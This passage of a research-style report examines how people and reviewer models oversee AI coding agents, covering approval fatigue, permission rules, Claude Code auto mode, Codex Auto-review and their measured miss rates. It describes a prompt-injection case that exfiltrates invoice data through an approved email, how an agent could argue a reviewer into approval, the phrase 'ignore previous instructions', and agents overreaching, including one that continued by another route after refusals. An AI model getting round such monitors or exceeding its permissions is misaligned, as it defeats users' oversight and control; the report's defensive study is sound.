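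In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show which terms the user signed and which order the merchant accepted, but they do not prove that the user read the terms carefully. If the user forgot to specify a size, the agent could buy shoes that do not fit and still have valid authorisation. The specification leaves others to decide who should bear the cost.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

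Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the system, those people must be able to understand its limitations, recognise the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it.

Depending on the risk, a system that people can monitor and interrupt may satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which does not generally require approval before each action. Its rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database, comes closest to an approval gate. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some police and border uses are exempt.

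As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply because an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

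Whether Article 14 covers an agent depends mainly on its use. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that maintains an online shop's code normally would not. An employer using the ranking agent could log every decision a manager approved, but the log alone would not show that the oversight was effective. A record of one manager approving 400 rejections in an hour would suggest that it was ineffective.

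## How well people review an agent's actions

An approval gate is worthwhile only if the reviewer refuses enough of the wrong actions. Researchers began to measure this in 2026. In the largest experiment, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands and approved the rest. One likely reason is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many approval requests.

### How people supervise agents

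Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study used interactive Claude Code sessions and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own agents on the company's public API. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the API data directly, so Claude classified each call. The company's 0.8% figure for irreversible calls comes from these classifications.

In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. In 73%, a person appeared to be involved in some way, though not necessarily by approving the action. Claude sometimes counted a person as involved when the transcript contained their message only because the agent was moderating or analysing it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, although some customers may review the work later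 in systems that Anthropic cannot see.

People were less involved in more complex tasks. According to Claude's analysis, people had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Supervision also changes with experience: as people get used to Claude Code, they approve more automatically but also interrupt more often.

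### Neglect or a change of method

Anthropic thinks these users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. Someone who reviews each action before it runs can refuse it and so rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run can only step in afterwards.

Anthropic also mentions less flattering explanations. At the time, Claude Code required approval for each action by default, so some new users may not have changed the setting yet. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction however closely they watch.

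It is also unclear whether people who monitor an agent catch the same problems an approval gate is meant to catch. People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include stopping a dangerous action, though some of the corrections may have done so. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers. Of them, 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

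Monitoring also comes too late for sudden, irreversible actions such as the PocketOS deletion.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether developers who grant agents more autonomy compensate by taking more care elsewhere. Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of development work, and how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. More autonomy was associated with less scrutiny in 48 of the 77 pairings, though the correlations were modest (0.16 to 0.43). Autonomy had no significant relationship with the use of safeguards in any of 110 pairings. The data are self-reports from volunteers and paid survey-takers, but they don't support the idea that the most permissive developers protect themselves in other ways.

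Practitioners describe both careful and careless habits when overseeing agents. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions on oversight, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers, and the same person may well do both, depending on the task.

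The shift away from approvals looks sensible for overseeing the quality of the work. But it removes a check on rare, destructive actions, and watching the agent does not replace that check unless something else, such as a sandbox, limits the damage.

### Approval rates and broad permissions

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. In March it had reported 93%. In a one-week sample, users of Amazon's coding agent Kiro approved 97.1% of requests, and Kiro asked before 15.8% of tool calls (Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*). At those rates, a Kiro user would see about 79 requests in a session of 500 tool calls and refuse about two of them.

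Many users have stopped seeing some or all of the prompts:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Claude Code users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% |
| Claude Code users who had ever turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Claude Code sessions that started with prompts off | 25% |
| Kiro sessions that started with prompts off | 13.4% |

As of June 2026, the share of Claude Code users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules are very broad. The rule `python:*` allows any command that begins with `python`, and a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules like `python:*`, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules.

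Frequent approval prompts can therefore leave people with less protection. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues that frustrated users switch to full access, where nothing restricts the agent. With prompts off, even an attentive user has no chance to reject a harmful action. The 97% figure excludes these sessions because it covers only the prompts that people still see.

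### Why a high approval rate does not prove inattention

Most requests are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve most of them. If p is again the share of requests that are wrong, and d and f are the chances that the reviewer refuses a wrong one and a correct one, the overall refusal rate is:

p × d + (1 − p) × f

Suppose that 1% of requests are wrong. Two very different reviewers would both refuse 3% of all requests:

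| Reviewer | Wrong actions refused (d) | Correct actions refused (f) | All requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every wrong action and is slightly overcautious | 100% | 2% | 3% |
| Refuses at random | 3% | 3% | 3% |

If only one request in 1,000 were wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, and an approval rate of 97% would mean that people refuse too many requests. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but sees such a high rate as a sign that many users approve them reflexively.

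It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual actions. The higher rate for plans is good evidence that people read them, since someone clicking by reflex would accept them. The low rate for actions is weaker evidence that people ignore commands, because a user may reject a safe plan in favor of another approach but seldom has a reason to object to `npm test`.

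Practitioners' accounts of their own habits are more informative. Among the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people tend to present themselves well. Most (76.6%) said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. This is a reasonable use of limited attention, provided that people can recognize dangerous requests at a glance.

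The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues were less careful about actions than about code. 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This was true of 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew about the risks were no more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more freely, but the gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

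*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for a decline in attention in records of 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed coding agents' pull requests during the first seven months of 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of pull requests written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything.

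The researchers think reflexive approval is the best explanation, arguing that a reviewer who had come to trust agents for good reasons would still inspect the code as closely. But they did not measure inspection, and if the agents' code improved during 2025, reviewers would also approve more of it and find less to comment on. Approval rose with each reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, which fits the researchers' explanation better, since improved agents should have raised approval among all reviewers over time. However, experience and date rise together for any one reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate, and the study has no direct measure of code quality. To measure how much reviewers miss, researchers need to know which requests are bad, and the simplest way is to plant bad ones.

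### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, which took place in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study concerned their approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

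The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's reviewer model, which blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
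| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a backup to auto mode. They refused only 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue among people using coding agents. Anthropic does not say how many testers saw the dangerous command late, or whether its timing was random. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may have been over-represented in the later group, which would exaggerate the decline.

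With more than a thousand testers, sampling error is small, at about two percentage points either way. Other features of the experiment matter more:

- The code was not the testers' own, and they had nothing to lose. Someone who assumes that a test environment is disposable may approve a deletion there that they would refuse at work. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.
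- The testers knew they were under evaluation. That may have made them more careful in general, or it may have focused them on finishing the coding task.
- Anthropic reports only the dangerous commands. A reviewer who refused everything would score 100%, so the comparison also needs the share of harmless commands that the testers and auto mode would each have stopped.
- The company was evaluating its own product and published the result to support making auto mode the default.

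Developers protecting a real project would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but even at three times that rate, they would still approve nearly 60% of them. Asking for approval can still be worthwhile when reviewers catch few errors. In the earlier example of a 1% chance of a $2,000 loss, each request costs $1, and a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors prevents an expected loss of $2.72 per request. At the 5% catch rate found late in sessions, asking only breaks even.

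Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions avoid the artificial setting of a test, but users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

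### People without a software background

When requests are few and easy to understand, people can do much better than the testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 proposed actions went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse each action rejected about 60% of these seven.

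Their answers varied widely with the action:

| Action beyond the task | Participants who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Participants spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision. They had only 18 to make, each in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so they had good reason to stay alert. Not every approval was a lapse, since many people might welcome an unrequested call to the airport. Approving a dangerous shell command is less a matter of taste, so the two experiments measure somewhat different things.

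Yan also let 35 other participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting, and reading private data. For each kind they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, they blocked less overreach than the participants who reviewed every action. The assigned work did not include reading private data, so choosing "never" for it would not have interfered with the work, but only 10 of the 35 did so.

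The middle option, "ask", only postpones the decision, so it is less cautious than it looks. Participants felt about equally in control under every arrangement Yan tested, so users' sense of control is a poor guide to how well they are protected.

### How a permitted step can complete a forbidden workflow

Even an attentive reviewer can approve the wrong action if the request leaves out what makes it wrong. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give this example:

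1. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only".
2. The agent reads a note from a vendor that contains a prompt injection.
3. Following the planted instruction, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`.
4. The agent asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Nothing in the request shows that the file contains the data the user wanted to keep private. To notice this, the reviewer would have to remember the original restriction and know how the agent made the file.

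The researchers built an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that connects these facts. It shows the user's instruction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and the combined effect, which is that the auditor would receive an attachment built from raw invoice rows. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that description, but still has to judge whether the action breaks the user's rule.

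Eighty volunteers tested the ledger and three simpler screens, with 20 people using each. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in total:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
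| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The ledger, with the same facts as the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the ledger may be no better at preventing unsafe approvals, though people did decide about five seconds faster with it. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 requests with either screen.

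In real use, unsafe requests would be far rarer than one in two. If they made up one in 1,000 and people behaved as they did with the ledger, people would refuse about 142 harmless requests for every 1,000 they saw and catch less than one unsafe request. More likely, they would become less suspicious, refusing fewer harmless requests but letting more unsafe ones through. Answering 79 requests at 33 seconds each would also take about 44 minutes. A screen this detailed therefore suits only a few consequential actions.

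### The monitor behind the ledger

A separate monitor program records each tool call and its effects in the ledger, without relying on the agent's own account. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor links it to everything that went into it, so `report.csv` stays linked to the raw invoice rows even if the agent copies or renames it. Before a consequential action, the monitor checks these links against the user's restriction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown.

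In a test on 120 unsafe and 120 harmless actions, the monitor detected 107 of the unsafe ones (89.2%) and raised five false alarms. Of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it detected 69. Without its memory of those steps, it detected only 16.

The monitor was also tested blocking actions by itself, including any it marked unknown. With one small model as the agent, attack runs that ended in an unsafe effect fell from 52 of 120 to six, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100. Both results depended on complete records. When some records were withheld, the monitor detected 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, and the agent completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks.

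A monitor that misses a violation could leave the person worse off, because a clear, confident statement of the action's effect may discourage further checking. Hossain and colleagues did not test how people respond to an incorrect statement, and they say a future study needs to do so.

### What a good approval request shows

Current products mostly give users far less information than the ledger does when asking for approval. Wang and colleagues found that a typical production prompt shows a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file edits give the user much more information. Uninformative prompts also contributed to some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

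For the command that deletes old test artifacts, a better request might look like this:

```text
You asked:    "Delete the old test artifacts"
Command:      find test-artifacts -type f -mtime +30 -delete
Effect:       deletes 412 files unchanged for more than 30 days
Largest:      failure-log-0312.txt (1.1 GB)
Undo:         not possible: git ignores this folder, no backup found
Not checked:  whether other programs use these files
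```

The programmer can see at once that the agent took "old" to mean 30 days, and may recognise the log they still need. The harness can produce every line without relying on the model's explanation, because it already has the user's message and the command, and can list the files by running the same `find` without `-delete`.

Showing reviewers an action's effect gives them something concrete to check. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the differences between old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to secrets and two other sensitive types of action without close review. Careful people may do both, so this does not prove that showing the differences makes people more careful.

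Many commands are harder to preview than `find` because their effects depend on the code they run. Caper, a system that Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Shall We Approve?*, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and reports what changed. It keeps the changes if the approver accepts them and discards them otherwise. The approver in their tests was a program, so the tests don't show how well people would use this information.

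The request should also show whether and how the user can reverse the action, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. They suggest reserving stronger warnings or a further confirmation for actions the user cannot easily reverse. The line that lists what the harness did not check serves a similar purpose to the ledger's "unknown", since a reviewer may otherwise take the lack of a warning as reassurance.

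Effective review also depends on which answers the user can give. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. A refusal may mean "not with this command" or "do not do this at all", and a single Deny button does not distinguish between the two. If an agent asks to read a password file, the user might want to refuse access to that file only, or to forbid any approach that needs the password.

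Approvals are ambiguous in the same way. Yan suggests that after several approvals of the same kind, the software could propose a narrow permanent rule, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than what the user wants. Asking the user to confirm the rule helps only if they read that request more carefully than the earlier ones. The software could make careful reading more likely by proposing the rule at the start of the next session, instead of after a long run of prompts, and by listing the past actions the rule would have allowed.

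## Using a second model to review actions

A harness can send a proposed action to a reviewer model instead of asking a person to approve it, as Claude Code does in auto mode and Codex does in Auto-review. Anthropic and OpenAI released these features in the spring of 2026. A reviewer's miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions it blocks.

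### How auto mode decides

Suppose again that a programmer tells Claude Code to "Delete the old test artifacts", and the model proposes the `find` command that deletes files unchanged for more than 30 days. As Anthropic documents it, auto mode handles the command like this:

1. The harness applies the user's permission rules.
2. If no rule applies, the harness runs actions that only read and most edits to files in the project folder. It sends nearly everything else, including this deletion, to the reviewer.
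3. The reviewer makes a fast check, answering only "yes" or "no" to blocking, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If the answer is "no", the command runs.
4. If the fast check flags the command, the reviewer reads the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding.
5. If the reviewer still blocks the command, the harness gives the agent a reason and tells it to find a safer approach instead of a way around the block.
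6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the harness asks the user.

A separate detector screens tool results for prompt injection before the agent reads them. If a web page contains something like "ignore previous instructions", the detector adds a warning to treat the page as suspect and return to the user's request.

Many users have rules such as `python:*`, which would let almost any command skip the reviewer. Auto mode suspends these broad rules until the user leaves the mode. Narrow rules such as `npm test` stay in force, though users can choose to send these commands to the reviewer too.

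The reviewer is instructed to judge what a command would do, not just how it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer considers the script's contents. By default, the reviewer blocks a forced folder deletion if the folder's name is stored in a variable whose value doesn't appear in the conversation. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness runs `git status` and shows the reviewer what the user would lose.

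The reviewer also has to judge what the user has permitted. Anthropic sorts its rules into four levels:

- Hard denials, such as sending secrets to an outside service, hold even if the user asks for the action.
- Soft denials cover destructive actions that the user can authorise.
- Allow rules make exceptions to soft denials.
- A specific request from the user overrides any soft denial that remains.

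A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work on a shared server, but "force-push this branch" does. Deleting the test artifacts is a borderline case. By default, the reviewer blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but the programmer did ask for a deletion, so the reviewer must decide whether "old" covers the files the agent picked.

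### Why the reviewer does not see the agent's arguments

Auto mode's reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. The harness removes the agent's own messages because, Anthropic explains, the agent could otherwise persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision by writing that "the user implicitly approved it earlier" or that a folder is certainly its own.

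The harness removes tool results from the reviewer's input because they may contain an attacker's instructions. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation", and the agent tries to do so. The reviewer never sees the file, but it can still reject the action because the user never asked to send passwords anywhere.

As a result, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepted this drawback in return for better resistance to injection. When it tested other combinations of inputs on cases of overreach, adding the agent's messages and tool results made the reviewer less accurate, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read. Showing the reviewer only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions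 the user had plainly requested.

Extra checks are needed when an agent delegates part of its task to a second agent, called a subagent. Because the first agent acts as the subagent's user, the subagent's reviewer would mistake any instruction the first agent invented for a genuine request. The reviewer therefore checks the task before the handover, when it can still compare the task with the real user's words. It checks the subagent's work again at the end, in case a prompt injection hijacked the subagent, and adds a warning to the report if it finds a problem.

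### How Codex Auto-review differs

Codex already confines its agent to a sandbox, so its reviewer acts only when the agent asks to go beyond the limits or make another call that needs approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
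| Reviewer denied, and the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Reviewer denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests, whereas auto-review did so for only three. The snapshot does not include how many of the 720 were dangerous, so it cannot be used to judge how accurate auto-review was.

Training rewards the main agent for completing tasks, so it may treat a boundary as one more obstacle. Trębacz and colleagues give this as a reason to use a separate reviewer instead of asking the agent to check itself. The reviewer's only job is to decide whether the action should run.

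OpenAI's *Auto-review* shows that the company made different choices about what the reviewer sees:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, web requests and outside tools | Requests to leave the sandbox, and other calls that need approval |
| Agent's messages | Hidden | Visible, except for private reasoning |
| Tool results | Hidden | Visible |
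| Limit on repeated blocks | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| At the limit | The harness asks the user | The harness ends the turn |

Codex's reviewer can therefore check whether job abc123 appeared in a list of the user's jobs. It can also look up missing facts with read-only commands, though it rarely does. But it is also exposed to the agent's explanations and any hostile text in the results.

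Claude Code would send the command that deletes the test artifacts to its reviewer, but Codex would normally run it without a review because the folder is inside the project, where the agent may write. Auto-review protects only what is outside the sandbox, so recovering deleted project files depends on git and backups.

### What the companies' tests found

In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The employees had refused the 52 overreaching actions at the time, or someone had flagged them later.

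| | Real calls blocked | Overreach missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast check, then reasoned check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic treats the blocked calls as false blocks. It calls the 17% "the honest number" because the figure comes from agents that were trying to help and went too far. With 52 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30% from sampling error alone. The set also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a model to notice too.

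In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the reviewer accepted this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of each new wording outweighed its benefits.

The practical effect of these rates depends on how common dangerous actions are. If 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones. The reviewer blocks about 83 of those and allows about 17. It also blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 400.

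| Share of actions that are dangerous | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, allowed | Harmless, blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |

So most blocks are probably mistakes, even though the reviewer rarely blocks a harmless action. A session of 500 actions would contain about two false blocks, which would be intolerable if each one ended the session. In auto mode, the agent usually finds another way to do the task instead.

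If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the fast check alone would miss only about seven of the 100 dangerous actions, but it would block nearly 8,500 harmless ones. Adding the reasoned check removes about 8,100 of those false blocks and lets through ten more dangerous actions. If each false block costs $1 in lost time, adding the reasoned check is worthwhile when the average dangerous action does less than about $800 of damage. On a live database, where a dangerous action could do more damage than that, the fast check alone would be better.

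OpenAI tested Auto-review on artificial cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer missed 9.7% of overreach cases and 0.7% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Including injections that tried to delete or tamper with data raised the injection miss rate to 9.8%, though OpenAI considers most of these extra cases too minor to block. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests that employees had approved.

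Invented cases may be easier to catch than real ones, since Anthropic's reviewer missed three times as many real cases of overreach as artificial data leaks. OpenAI's 9.7% therefore does not show that Auto-review catches more overreach than auto mode. Anthropic says that whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. It is a large improvement for someone who had turned all prompts off, but arguably worse for someone who reads every request carefully.

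### Evidence from later testing and use

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository is public and which data the agent may share.

Apollo tested the new version on more attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% (Anthropic). The gain on unseen attacks suggests that the extra information helped generally, not just on the examples Apollo had supplied. Because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude does unprompted, the 7% is not an estimate of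 misses in ordinary work.

Among flagged sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't requested was less than half as common in auto mode as with manual approval. Serious harm means harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, and auto mode did better at every level of severity that Anthropic tested. But if Anthropic's safety systems also flag sessions in which auto mode blocked a harmful attempt, those sessions would lower auto mode's percentage by adding to its total without adding any harm. The sessions also came only from users who had agreed to share their data, and a model judged whether the user had asked for each harmful action, which is the judgement that is hardest for auto mode's reviewer.

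Customer reports are even weaker evidence. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published by Anthropic, the payroll software company Gusto reports that about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May included a block. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 actions has about a 10% chance of containing a block even if every action is harmless.

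### When nobody has stated the rule

The most thorough independent test is *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026). It tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling computing jobs and cleaning up old branches. An answer key for each task listed what the agent was allowed to change, and any action on something else counted as out of scope.

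| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that any of the three reviewers could tell out-of-scope actions from authorised ones. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorised ones. Its false-block rate is far above the 0.4% in Anthropic's test because nearly all of these actions changed or deleted something in a shared system, which most everyday tool calls do not do.

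In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of ticket numbers without saying whose files, but the answer key permitted deleting only the user's own. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files as well, and the reviewer allowed it. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke only rules of this kind, which appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so a human reviewer with the same information could only have guessed whether the action was allowed.

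Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the missing rule, for instance that the agent may delete only files that belong to a named user and project. They sent the same recorded actions to the reviewers again:

| Reviewer | Misses before | Misses after | False blocks before | False blocks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
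| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The paper's abstract gives this drop in misses for the 132 actions, while its detailed counts cover all 143. The "before" figures differ from the earlier table because the researchers ran the reviewers again, and a reviewer does not always give the same answer. Claude Code's reviewer missed 10, 13 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs.

Stating the rule reduced both misses and false blocks, whereas most safeguards reduce one but increase the other. Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not reduce both. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more harmful actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever it reached the reasoned check, and the harness treats a refusal as a block. These refusals also raised false blocks on a separate set of 224 harmless actions from 23 to 134.

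Tool results helped the reviewer only when the rules were clear. In a common test procedure with ten model settings, misses stayed near 60% under the original requests, whether or not the reviewer saw tool results. With the rules stated, misses were 9% without tool results and 2% with them. The difference was largest for cancelling jobs by number, where misses fell from 60% to 4%. Anthropic accepted this disadvantage when it hid tool results from its reviewer.

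Some of Codex's remaining misses were actions that its reviewer approved despite identifying that the user had not permitted them. The reviewer rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the rules stated, it rated 30 actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. Its explanations usually mentioned that the effects were small or reversible.

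Clear rules helped the agents themselves even more. When the researchers repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentences, the three agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Such actions were also rare in the original runs when the user named the exact target.

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) reports a similar effect in a test with 28 written rules and 2,643 artificial tool calls. Adding examples of what each rule does and does not cover helped all 23 models tested catch more violations, and 21 of them also raised fewer false alarms. Beno works for Agent Approve, which sells approval tools, but the agreement with Yang and colleagues makes the result more credible. With the examples, one model caught 98.2% of violations, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. Each check with this model cost about a twentieth of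 a cent. At that price, the cost of asking is close to zero in the earlier formula, and false blocks become the main drawback.

### How an 89% catch rate fits with a 54% miss rate

Auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers, yet missed more than half of the out-of-scope actions in the November study. The two tests asked different things of the reviewer:

| Test of auto mode | What made the action wrong | Missed |
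|---|---|---|
| Planted commands | The command was plainly dangerous | 11% |
| Anthropic's real cases of overreach | The user's permission did not stretch that far | 17% |
| November study, original requests | It usually broke a rule that nobody had stated | 54% |
| November study, rules stated | It broke a rule in the request | 8% |

A reviewer can recognise a plainly dangerous command from the command itself. But a command to delete a colleague's experiment files looks the same as one to delete the user's own, and only the user or the organisation knows which files the agent has permission to delete.

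The rows come from different versions of auto mode, and the November study covers only 24 of its out-of-scope actions. The study also deliberately used tasks with ambiguous requests, so a 54% miss rate is unlikely in ordinary work. The rules in the last row were complete because they came directly from the answer key. Real users may forget a rule or state it wrongly, and the study did not test partial rules.

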